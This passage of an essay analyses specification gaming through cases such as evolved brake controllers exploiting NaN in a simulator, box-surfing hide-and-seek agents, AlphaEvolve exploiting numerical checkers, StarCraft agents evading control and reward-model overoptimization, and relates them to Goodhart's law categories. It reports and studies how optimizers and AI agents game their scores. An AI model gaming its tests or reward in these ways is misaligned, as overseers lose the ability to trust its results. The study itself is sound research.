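In their account, the fault was an *overflow*, which happens when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. For example, a counter with 16 binary digits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. The number 65,536 needs a seventeenth digit, which the counter drops, so it stores 0. Suppose a simulator used this counter to record force in units of 10 newtons. The cable's limit of 360 kilonewtons would be 36,000 units. A pull of 655.36 kilonewtons, nearly twice the limit, would be recorded as 0, and a pull of 700 kilonewtons as about 45 kilonewtons. A program that braked somewhat too hard would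 be penalized, but one that braked far harder might not be.

Overflow explains the low stress but not why the aircraft stopped. With no force on it, the aircraft should run off the end of the cable, unless the simulator slowed it with one value of the force and recorded another. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) gives a different account that fits the result better. In that account, the programs returned "not-a-number" (NaN), the value computers use for the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. Returning NaN at a specific point in the landing made the simulator reach its goal without using any energy.

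Feldt doesn't print the faulty code, but a hypothetical simulator shows how this could work. Computers treat any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false. If the simulator kept going only while the aircraft's speed was greater than zero, it would end the landing as soon as the speed became NaN, as though the aircraft had stopped there. A check for a force greater than 360 kilonewtons would also come out false. A program that did nothing for 275 metres and then returned NaN would collect no penalties.

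Lehman and colleagues also put the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt put it on a runway in his own papers. Feldt is one of their co-authors, so both accounts are first-hand, but he wrote his own sixteen years earlier. His programs used floating-point numbers, in which a value that is too large becomes "infinity" instead of rolling over to zero. The two accounts may still describe the same fault, because infinity minus infinity is NaN ("not a number"), and Java, the language of his simulator, turns NaN into 0 when a program converts it to a whole number.

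Once the exploit appeared, it soon took over the whole population. The settings Feldt later published suggest how fast this could happen. He evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations and chose parents by *tournament*, taking five programs at random and letting the best one reproduce. If one program has a perfect score and every copy keeps the exploit, copies make up about half of the population after four generations and 96 percent after five.

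The takeover made the fault easy to find, because Feldt could see it by tracing a landing by almost any program. He corrected the simulator, checked the rest of it for similar faults and started again. The task was then much harder. Feldt ran the corrected search 80 times and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300.

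His 1998 paper does not mention the exploit, but it warns that the evaluation environment is a "single point of failure" because it evaluates every program. This was a particular danger for his original plan, because programs evolved with the same faulty simulator could all have learned the same trick, and a majority vote would not have exposed it.

### Searching for faults on purpose

Feldt then used evolved programs to examine the requirements themselves. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he evolved 400 controllers and mapped the combinations of mass and speed at which most of them failed. Many braked light, fast aircraft too hard, apparently because they made poor use of information about mass. Others pulled too hard on the hook at masses and speeds next to the points where the specification set a limit. He suggested asking the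 client whether they wanted a limit only at certain points or one that varied smoothly with mass and speed. None of the 400 controllers exceeded the cable limit, which might mean that a weaker and cheaper cable would do.

These conclusions depend on evolved programs having trouble with the same things as human programmers. Feldt admits that they might not. His controllers had no memory of their own, for example, and one with memory might have had less trouble with the light aircraft.

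His next project was a tool that searched for tests instead of controllers. It combined small pieces of test code and rewarded combinations that made the software do something it had not done in earlier tests. The score therefore rewarded the kind of unexpected behaviour that had ruined the first braking experiment. The programmer then decided whether the behaviour was correct. In a small case study, the tool found faults both in a program and in its specification. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start *search-based software engineering*, the use of search algorithms on programming problems.

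Feldt noticed that few researchers described such exploits in their final papers. He quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who wrote of the loopholes evolution finds, "The bugs are never reported in any publication". This is one reason most of the cases below come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. It also means that nobody knows how common the exploits are.

### Carbon atoms in the same place

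William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who were looking for new arrangements of carbon atoms similar to the *buckyball*, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. Low-energy arrangements tend to be stable, so the search scored each one by its energy in a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found very low energies by putting every atom at the same point.

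The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics. Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model so that atoms could not overlap and ran the search again. It found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues don't give the energy formula, but a standard type of formula shows how a tested model can fail like this. Let r be the distance between two atoms, with r = 1 as their preferred distance. Choose units so that the energy at that distance is −1:

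E(r) = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶.

The first term describes the atoms' repulsion at close range, and the second describes their attraction. At half the preferred distance the energy is about +275, so the atoms push apart strongly, as real atoms do. But as r approaches zero, the first term never exceeds e¹², about 163,000, while the second grows without limit. At r = 0.2 the energy is about −16,500, and it keeps falling as r shrinks. Real atoms still repel each other at such distances because their nuclei have the same charge.

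A physicist who starts with a sensible molecule and lets the atoms move a little at a time may never notice the error, because the atoms would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1,700 to reach it. An evolutionary algorithm can jump past the barrier by making large random changes to the atoms' positions. The model had presumably passed its tests because none of them covered the region beyond the barrier, as in extremal Goodhart.

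### A lens 20 metres thick

Lens designers usually trace rays of light through a planned system and measure how well they focus. A computer can then adjust the shapes and spacing of the lenses to improve the result, often with an expert's guidance. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007), Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues aimed to replace that expert with an evolutionary algorithm.

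For one lens design problem, an earlier paper had used a different optimization method to identify two families of designs that were probably the best possible. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolved design beat them by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A glass lens that thick would weigh nearly 400 kilograms even if it were only 10 centimetres across.

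The optics could have been modeled correctly, because light bends by the same law at the surfaces of thick and thin lenses. The problem statement set no limit that ruled out the lens, though a human expert would have rejected it without one. According to *An AI Curriculum for Learning Lens Design*, automated methods still struggle to find better designs far from their starting point while avoiding shapes that make no physical sense.

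### Rocks that no geologist would accept

Geologists study underground rock by setting off small explosions and recording the echoes. Marc Schoenauer, a French computer scientist, used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of the rock from the echoes. His fitness function was a standard criterion in the field, based on how well the waves align.

The search found layouts with very high scores, and the team was delighted until an expert looked at the results. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and the expert wrote that they could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

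Different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes. In a simplified example, an echo that returns after two seconds could come from a boundary 2 kilometres down if sound travels through the rock at 2 kilometres per second, or from 3 kilometres down if it travels at 3. Recording at several places rules out some possibilities but not necessarily all. Geologists reject many of the rest because they know how rock forms, but Schoenauer's score included none of that knowledge.

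### An error in the code, a formula out of range and an unwritten requirement

| Search | G | M | Overlooked influence | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake | Software that stops real aircraft safely | Total penalty over simulated landings | Numbers that the simulator mishandled | Arithmetic error in the code |
| Carbon | A new structure that could exist | Energy according to the physicists' model | False low energies for overlapping atoms | Formula used outside its valid range |
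| Lens | A better system that someone could build | Optical performance within the formal specification | Freedom to make the glass as thick as the search liked | Requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Underground layout | The real arrangement of the rock | Alignment of the waves | Freedom to choose rock formations that don't occur in nature | Requirement that nobody wrote down |

Lehman and colleagues classify these cases differently. They list Feldt's case as a bug, and group the other three as fitness functions that lacked the experts' unstated knowledge. The carbon case could go in either group, because every physicist knows that atoms can't share a point, but the model also calculated the wrong energy for atoms that did. A model with the correct energies would have given the overlapping atoms a very poor score without any extra rule. By contrast, even a perfect ray tracer would have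 given the 20-metre lens a good score.

The difference affects how each problem can be fixed. Feldt could correct the simulator and keep his score, much as Sims did after his swimmers exploited the integration error. A formula corrected at one edge can still be exploited at others, as the physicists found on their second run. For the lens, a maximum thickness would be enough, and it's easy to add once someone has seen the problem. The geologist's objection is harder to turn into a score, because an expert can recognise an impossible landscape without being able to list everything that makes it impossible.

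All four results were extreme enough for someone to notice. A search that proposed a lens 20 centimetres thick could easily have been mistaken for a success, even though the lens might also have been too expensive to make.

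## Learning systems that exploited simulators and numerical checkers

Most of the cases so far come from evolutionary algorithms. *Reinforcement learning* instead improves one controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error, without a population or mutation. The program lets the policy act, adds up its rewards, and adjusts the policy's numerical weights so that actions that did better than expected become more likely. But the designers' intentions still affect the policy only through the rewards, so exploiting a loophole can earn as much reward as the intended behaviour.

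### Hide-and-seek in a simulated arena

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied whether competition alone would lead software agents at OpenAI to use tools. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place. A round lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move during the first 96, so the hiders had time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10, and agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

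The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million rounds later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million rounds, or about 91 billion time steps, the seekers began to ride on boxes.

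An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the floor. A seeker dragged a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, grabbed the box and pushed itself forward. The box moved with it, and the seeker "surfed" to the fort and jumped inside. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing forward means pushing the crate backward. Sims's self-striking jumpers also moved without pushing against anything outside themselves, but their impossible force came from a fault in the collision code. The seeker's impossible force came from the movement rule the designers had written, which the MuJoCo physics engine carried out.

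Without any change to the rule, the hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building a fort, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. The trade site Packt Hub repeated the company's list of examples.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | Kind of fault |
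|---|---|---|
| Seekers surfed on boxes | A movement force that needed no footing | False physics in a rule the designers wrote |
| Hiders removed ramps from the play area | Errors in how the engine handled contact | False physics in the engine |
| Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot upward | Probably the same kind of contact error | False physics in the engine |
| Hiders took a box and ran away endlessly | No penalty for leaving the play area | Weak scoring rule |

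Like Sims's toppling creatures, the hiders that ran out of the arena broke no law of motion. A penalty for leaving the arena stopped them. The list describes this running away as rare but gives no frequencies for the ramp exploits, so it is hard to judge how much those exploits mattered.

Whether surfing was a failure depends on the goal. Baker and colleagues hoped to see strategies emerge from competition, and they count surfing as one of the six that did. At the end of the paper, however, they list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Surfing into a fort is a clever way to win the game, but a physical robot could not copy it.

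The exploit also appeared even though Baker and colleagues varied team sizes, the number and shape of boxes, starting positions and walls from round to round. When they reduced this variation by leaving out the walls, only two or four strategies appeared, and surfing, the fifth, did not. The varied arenas encouraged tool use, but they all had the same movement rule, so the variation did not discourage surfing.

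### Why the best simulated score is too high on average

Roboticists who train policies in simulation rarely know the exact friction, masses or delays of the real machine, so they guess. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimizing a policy against such guesses overestimates its performance, even when the guesses are right on average. They call this overestimate *simulation optimization bias*.

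Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ. The engineer wants the policy with the highest average over all plausible simulators,

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)],

but can run only a sample of n simulators. The search therefore maximizes the sample average

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

For a policy chosen in advance, this average is fair. It may be too high or too low, but its expected value is J(θ). A search doesn't choose in advance, since it picks the winner after seeing the scores. Take any policy θ′. Whichever simulators the engineer draws, the highest sample average is at least as high as the one for θ′:

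max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ′).

Taking the expected value of both sides gives

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ′)] = J(θ′).

This is true of every θ′, including the policy that is truly best, so

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

The bias is the left side minus the right. It is zero only if the truly best policy also ranks first, or ties for first, in every sample the engineer might draw.

Suppose a robot has two gaits and its floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. A long stride covers 10 metres on a grippy floor and none on a slippery one, an average of 5. A sliding shuffle covers 6 metres on a grippy floor and 8 on a slippery one, an average of 7. The engineer samples some floors, simulates both gaits on them and keeps whichever gait does better.

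| Floors sampled | Average winning score in simulation | Bias | True average of the gait chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 7.15 | 0.15 | 6.66 |

With one floor, the stride wins half the time with 10 metres, and the shuffle wins the other half with 8. The winning score averages 9, although no gait truly averages more than 7. The robot then averages only 6, because half the time the engineer has picked the stride, which is the worse gait. Of the 3-metre shortfall, 2 metres come from the bias in the winning score and 1 from choosing the wrong gait.

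The bias cannot grow as the engineer adds simulators. A gait's average score over three floors equals the average of its scores on the three possible pairs of floors. Each pair could have a different winning gait, so the best three-floor score is at most the average of the best scores on the pairs. The expected winning score is therefore no higher with three floors than with two, and the same argument works for any number of floors.

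Muratore and colleagues illustrate this bias with a catapult passenger who is on either Mars or Venus, does not know which, and wants to set the spring to fly as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, they put the bias at about 0.9 metres of height.

Neither floor in the robot example contains any false physics. The stride really does cover 10 metres when the floor is grippy, and the high score comes from which floor the engineer happened to draw. Suppose instead that every copy of the simulator has the same bug, which lets a third gait score 50 on either floor, while a real robot that tried it would fall over. The winning score is now 50 in every sample, and the best expected score is also 50, so the simulation optimization bias is exactly zero. The formula compares a few simulators with all the simulators the engineer might have drawn, so it doesn't measure an error they all share.

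### What randomized simulators repair

Training one policy on many simulators with different parameters is called *domain randomization*. Jakobi's noise method of 1997 was an early version. Muratore and colleagues added a way to decide when the policy has seen enough simulators:

1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of simulators.
2. Train several reference policies, each on a fresh set, starting from the candidate.
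3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how far the candidate falls behind.
4. Estimate an upper limit for the average gap by resampling the recorded gaps. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

The reference policies require a lot of computation and serve only to measure the final policy's weakness. If a policy trained on different simulators can easily beat the candidate on those simulators, the candidate has adapted too closely to the ones it was trained on.

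They tried this on two machines that need constant correction, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. They compared their policies with ones from EPOpt, an existing method that also randomizes the simulator, and with ones trained on a single simulator using the manufacturer's parameter values. In simulated tests, they changed one parameter at a time. The single-simulator policies performed worse when the friction or the action delay changed, while both randomized methods maintained their performance over a wider range. EPOpt gave up some performance under normal conditions to do better under hard ones.

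On the real machines, each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. The randomized policies mostly worked without further training, unlike those trained on a single simulator. The machines are small and their equations are well understood, which makes it easier to choose parameter ranges that include the real values. The method's guarantee also covers only other simulators drawn from the same range.

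*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a bound on how much worse a policy trained in simulators does in the real environment than the best possible policy. It treats training as a game in which the policy is placed in one of several environments without knowing which. If the set of simulators is finite, or varies smoothly enough, the policy's total loss relative to the best possible policy grows more slowly than the length of the task. If the loss grew with the square root of the length, for instance, it would be 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the loss per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound is useful only if the real environment behaves like some member of the set, which it does not if every simulator in the set allows surfing.

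One way to make the score reflect real performance is to choose the range of simulators by testing on the real robot. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports that a fixed range is often enough, but it introduces a method that adjusts the range automatically. The program picks a range, trains a policy in simulation, runs it on the real robot, and uses the result to pick the next range. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, describes this as two nested searches. The inner search looks for a policy that scores well in simulation, and the outer search looks for simulator settings that lead to a policy that scores well on the real robot.

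In the robot example, the third gait would fail its first real trial, and the outer search would move away from the settings that produced it. But if the bug is in the program's code and appears at every setting, the outer search can't avoid it, and somebody has to fix the code, as Sims and Feldt did.

### Functions that exploited numerical integration

Mathematical searches don't need a physics simulator, but their checkers usually approximate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports on 67 problems tried with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm that replaces random mutation with a large language model, which reads programs that scored well and writes altered versions. It matched the best known answers in most cases and improved on several. It also found loopholes, a behavior the researchers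 call a "cheating phenomenon".

The clearest example came from the first problem they attempted. Take a function f that is never negative, shift a copy of it along the line by a distance t, multiply the two and measure the area under the product. This is the overlap at t. The problem asks how large the smallest overlap can be for shifts from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the total area under f:

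score = (smallest overlap for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1) / (total area)².

Mathematicians had already found a function that scores 0.37 and proved that no function can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

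They don't describe the functions further, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Let f equal 1 along a stretch of length 2 and 0 elsewhere. The smallest overlap is 1, at a shift of 1, and the total area is 2, so the true score is 1/2² = 0.25. Suppose the checker estimates the total area from 100 evenly spaced points and the overlap from random points. If f also has a very narrow dip to 0.5 at each of the 100 points, the true areas hardly change and the random points almost never land in a dip, but the checker measures a total area of 1 instead of 2. The score rises from 0.25 to 1, more than twice the proven maximum.

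The checker gives the dipped function the same score as a legitimate one with half the height at the 100 points. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how language models exploit their scores, describe this as compression, in which an evaluator gives the same score to many different outputs and a strong search can find the bad ones. An objective checker can still be wrong, as the invented one is, but they note that people often assume automatic checkers are robust because their verdicts are objective.

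Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width. They had used step functions on similar problems and improved the known bounds. A step function is constant across each step, so the checker can't miss anything between sample points. The function's overlap with a shifted copy of itself changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so the smallest overlap always occurs at a whole-step shift, as long as the range of shifts ends on one. The checker can therefore calculate the score from a finite sum instead of estimating it.

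Moving the sample points at random for every test would also remove the reward for fixed dips, much as Jakobi's method does for simulators. But random estimates are sometimes too high, and a search that keeps the best of thousands of candidates would tend to keep those whose scores were too high by chance. This is the same simulation optimization bias, with sample points in place of simulators.

An irregular solution can still be valid. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve found a step function with 50,000 pieces that validly raised a bound from about 0.889 to 0.961, though Georgiev and colleagues describe the function as highly irregular and difficult to plot. Nobody can judge these functions by eye, whereas Sims could see that a twitching swimmer was absurd.

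### Rounding errors and the cost of exact checks

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ therefore gives 0 instead of 1. Such small errors matter when a score depends on whether a function is slightly above or slightly below zero.

One AlphaEvolve problem scored a function by the last point at which it changed sign, with earlier points scoring better. Many of the candidate functions touched zero at several places without crossing it. A rounding error at such a place could hide a shallow crossing and make the last sign change appear earlier than it was. Georgiev and colleagues used a fast "leaky" checker with ordinary arithmetic and a slow one that stores numbers as exact fractions. For a related problem about how densely spheres can fill space, they had to use extended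 precision and exact fractions.

They often use a quick check during the search and a stricter one at the end. For example, after estimating the size of polynomials by sampling points around a circle, they tested the winners again with more points. The final check catches a false winner but does not recover the time the search spent on it. If an exploit has already taken over the population, as in Feldt's aircraft experiment, few valid candidates may remain.

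Some of the unwanted results came from weak scoring rules rather than approximation, as with the missing penalty for runaway hiders. In a search for a counterexample to a conjectured inequality, constant functions scored almost as well as a counterexample would, because they satisfy the inequality with exact equality, but they were of no use to mathematicians. The score was calculated correctly, so the researchers changed the rule by adding a penalty for functions that were nearly constant.

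In another problem, the researchers wrongly believed they knew the exact region of values for which a certain inequality holds. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out all other values, but it could not rule out as many as they expected. They had forgotten the effect of one of their own conditions, that the roots of each polynomial must add up to zero. The result led them to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

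*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design tests "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" and to supply the proofs. Georgiev and colleagues automated some of that work. For one family of sets in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof of AlphaEvolve's construction, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An exploit of rounding or sampling would fail at that stage, because Lean accepts only a valid proof of the stated theorem. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for the third system, and the researchers checked it by hand.

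## How well the four categories fit the cases

In most of the cases so far, a design scored higher than it deserved. One equation covers them:

M = G + C.

C is the part of the score due to the unmodelled channel. For a radio circuit, it is the credit earned by passing on a signal from a PC, and for a twitching swimmer, it is the speed gained from false energy. Sometimes the channel lowers G instead of raising M. The 20-metre lens focused light as well as its score indicated, but nobody would build it, so nearly all of its score was C.

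Manheim and Garrabrant allow for both. Their ignored additional cause can act on the metric, as in the model given earlier, or on the goal:

G ~ normal(X + M, σ²).

Here the goal varies randomly around the sum of the metric and an overlooked influence, X. For the lens, X is a large negative number representing the penalty for being impossible to make, and C is −X.

A toy example helps test the categories. Suppose an engineer has tested 10,000 conventional designs whose true values, G, are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. C is zero for all of them, so M equals G. A search then tries stranger designs and finds one with G = 0.1 and C = 0.9. Its M is 1.0, the highest of all, so an engineer who always takes the top scorer would replace a design worth 0.8 with one worth 0.1. The correlation between M and G across all 10,001 designs is still 0.9992, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

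### Regressional: errors with thick tails

In regressional Goodhart, the top scorer owes part of its score to an error that affects ordinary designs too. The toy example has no such error, because C is zero for every ordinary design. Retesting the winner would not expose the exploit, because it raises the score every time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what noise alone can do. They were studying *reward models*, neural networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. To have a G they could measure, they let one large reward model stand in for the humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it. If G is normally distributed with mean Ḡ, and the noise is independent, normal and zero on average, then

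E[G | M] = Ḡ + (M − Ḡ) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is always positive, so the expected goal value always rises with the score. In the toy example, G falls as M rises from 0.8 to 1.0, which this formula can't produce. The true score in their experiments also rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise had a less convenient distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

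An exploit suggests a different distribution, because C is almost always zero but occasionally enormous. This resembles an error with a *thick tail*, whose extreme values occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same equation with an error that is independent of G. It calls the effect *weak* when raising M further stops helping G and *strong* when it starts harming G. With normal errors, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors, where the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x, the correlation can turn negative.

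A power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and the engineer keeps only designs that score at least 2. A design with G = 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, while a design with G = 0 needs an error of at least 2. If the probability density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5, the designs with G = 1 that pass score 2.67 on average, and those with G = 0 score 3.33. As the threshold rises further, the expected G of the designs above it falls back to 0.5, the average before any selection.

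El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation is ρ, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the designs. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14 percent. For the toy example the limit is about 4 percent, or 400 designs. Their average G is 0.78, so an engineer who picks one at random does far better than one who takes the winner.

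*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result. If the error is independent of G and has a tail that is thick enough, and sufficiently thicker than G's, designs that score above a very high threshold are on average no better than designs chosen without looking at the score. If the error has a light enough tail and G has no upper limit, the expected G grows without limit as the threshold rises. The paper points out that when the sum of two thick-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one is huge, not because both are fairly large. The radio circuits match this description, since they oscillated no better than the random circuits Layzell started from.

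These theorems apply to the cases only loosely. Kwa and colleagues note that a quantity with finitely many possible values can't strictly have a thick tail, though it can behave as if it did when the values are large enough. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because in the real cases C often replaces G. A circuit that relays a PC's signal is not generating one, and a tower that falls over doesn't walk.

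Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their examples, G averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and designs with a low G tend to have larger errors. Among designs that score above a high threshold m, the expected G is then roughly

(η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, this gives 0.01 when b = 3 and 0.0001 when b = 5. So G heads for its minimum instead of its average, and it gets there faster when the tail is thinner. When large errors are rarer, only a design with a very low G is likely to have one.

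The labels also depend on the definition. Majka and El-Mhamdi call an effect strong when G goes to its minimum, so the toy example, where G stops at 0.1, is weak. Under the 2024 definition the example is strong, because further optimization did harm.

Thick tails therefore explain how badly selection can fail, but C fits the regressional category poorly if it is treated as noise. An engineer can estimate ordinary noise from a sample of ordinary designs, but such a sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If one random design in 100,000 contains an exploit, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a search of a million random designs would find about ten. Thompson's run made about 250,000 tests, and it did not rely on luck alone because selection preserved each small gain.

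The regressional category fits better where the error changes each time the test conditions are sampled. One example is the robot that looked best on a small sample of simulated floors, since testing it on a fresh sample would correct the score.

### Extremal: the region where C stops being zero

Extremal Goodhart looks more promising because, in the toy example, the old relation fails in a range that ordinary designs don't reach. The toy numbers fit the formula for a *change in regime*, with G = M below a boundary at M = 0.8 and G = M − 0.9 above it.

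This fit is partly an accident. Suppose the search also finds a design with G = 0.1 and C = 0.4. It scores 0.5, in the middle of the ordinary range, about the same as hundreds of designs that don't use the channel. Its use of the channel separates it from them, but no boundary on the score does. Layzell's radios were like this, since a steady oscillator at the right frequency would have outscored them. The category includes them only if the formula is about regions of design space rather than ranges of the score, and the verbal definition allows that.

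The other extremal form, *model insufficiency*, fits Euler's method in Sims's simulator, whose errors stayed small until a creature twitched. It also fits the energy formula for carbon atoms, which was accurate near the distances where physicists had tested it.

A model can fail in this way even if only one number in it is wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score came from a simulated user whose tastes drifted less than the real user's. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a G of 56,539, but the setting with the highest M had a G of 986, less than 2 percent of that. Because the settings were only drawn at random, the failure did not need an agent or even an evolutionary algorithm.

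Gao and colleagues found something similar with a method called best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. They tried up to 60,000 answers. The true score followed

R = d · (α − β · d),

where d measures how far the kept answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. R rises until d = α/(2β) and falls after that. They link α to regressional effects and think that extremal effects, in which the reward model meets answers unlike those it was trained on, are mostly responsible for β.

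Extremal Goodhart also assumes a region where someone observed the proxy tracking the goal. That region is easiest to identify when the simulator is a trained neural network. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game *Doom*. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed. A policy like this fails in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that it usually works by visiting situations far from the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

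Thompson's and Layzell's searches started from random circuits, and nobody had checked how well the score tracked the goal among those. Engineers trusted the scores because of their experience with circuits that people had designed, so the searches began outside the familiar region. The category still applies if the engineers' earlier experience counts as the starting region. The 10,000 conventional designs in the toy example represent that experience.

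### Causal: whether loading a circuit is an intervention

The radio looks like metric manipulation. It raised the reading on Layzell's frequency converter without producing any oscillation, much as a hairdryer raises the reading on a thermometer. Radio waves from the PCs had no effective path to the converter until Layzell's equipment created one during the search by closing switches. Layzell didn't know about the path, but Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal effects can come from simple lack of foresight, so his ignorance doesn't rule out this category.

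Their distinction between selection and intervention suggests a test. Suppose Layzell had used no search algorithm and had instead drawn circuits at random from all those his board could form, keeping whichever scored best. Those circuits include the radios, and each has a fixed score and a fixed value in that room. If he drew enough circuits, he could end up with a radio and the same failure. Selection alone is enough to produce the failure, so the failure isn't causal in their sense. Loading a circuit is a physical act, but every circuit that works as intended also gets its score that way.

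Whether the search is selection or control depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the set of possible circuits, the search only chooses among them, but if it is the laboratory, each test rewires part of it. Manheim and Garrabrant take the first view in a footnote, where they treat evolution as selection. I think that view is more useful here because the designers were choosing a circuit, not trying to control the laboratory.

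The gate that returned its current through Layzell's oscilloscope comes closer to a causal failure, because the regulator's own measurement helped the gate work. Selection still had to find a gate that depended on the oscilloscope, so the failure is only partly causal.

Learning systems raise the same problem of description. *AI Finds A Way* reports on software agents that commanded units in the game *StarCraft II* and were rewarded for winning. Their rewards rose because they had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in opponent software then took over their units and fought competently. This sounds causal if we consider a single match, in which the agents cut the link between their own skill and the result. But we can also say that training selected a policy that happened to run away.

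The researchers stopped this by changing the rules at the boundary, so *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case as a weakness of the environment. If they had penalised the agents for the takeover instead, the same behaviour would have been classified under flawed rewards.

Gao and colleagues use the causal label more loosely. In their example, informative answers are both long and good, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting on its score produces long answers that are no better. They expect this to behave like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call it causal, because nobody intervened.

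### Adversarial: whether a process without goals can be an adversary

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own, and a string of 1,800 bits has no goals. If evolution counted as an adversary because it selects for M, so would a spreadsheet that sorts basketball players by height. The category would then cover every optimizer and no longer distinguish between cases.

Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as occurring when a policy "actively manipulates the proxy". In 2022 they judged their language models too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might break down for stronger systems. An evolutionary algorithm with random mutation is far from able to manipulate a proxy in this sense, because it has no representation of the test that it could use to plan.

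Evolution can find a loophole as reliably as something that is looking for one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the four categories as separating harmless drift from optimization that seeks the gap between proxy and goal. Feldt's brake programs fit neither description, because they converged on the gap almost at once even though nothing in the population was seeking it. The paper also attributes the gap to the proxy and not to the optimizer's intent, which fits the evolved cases better.

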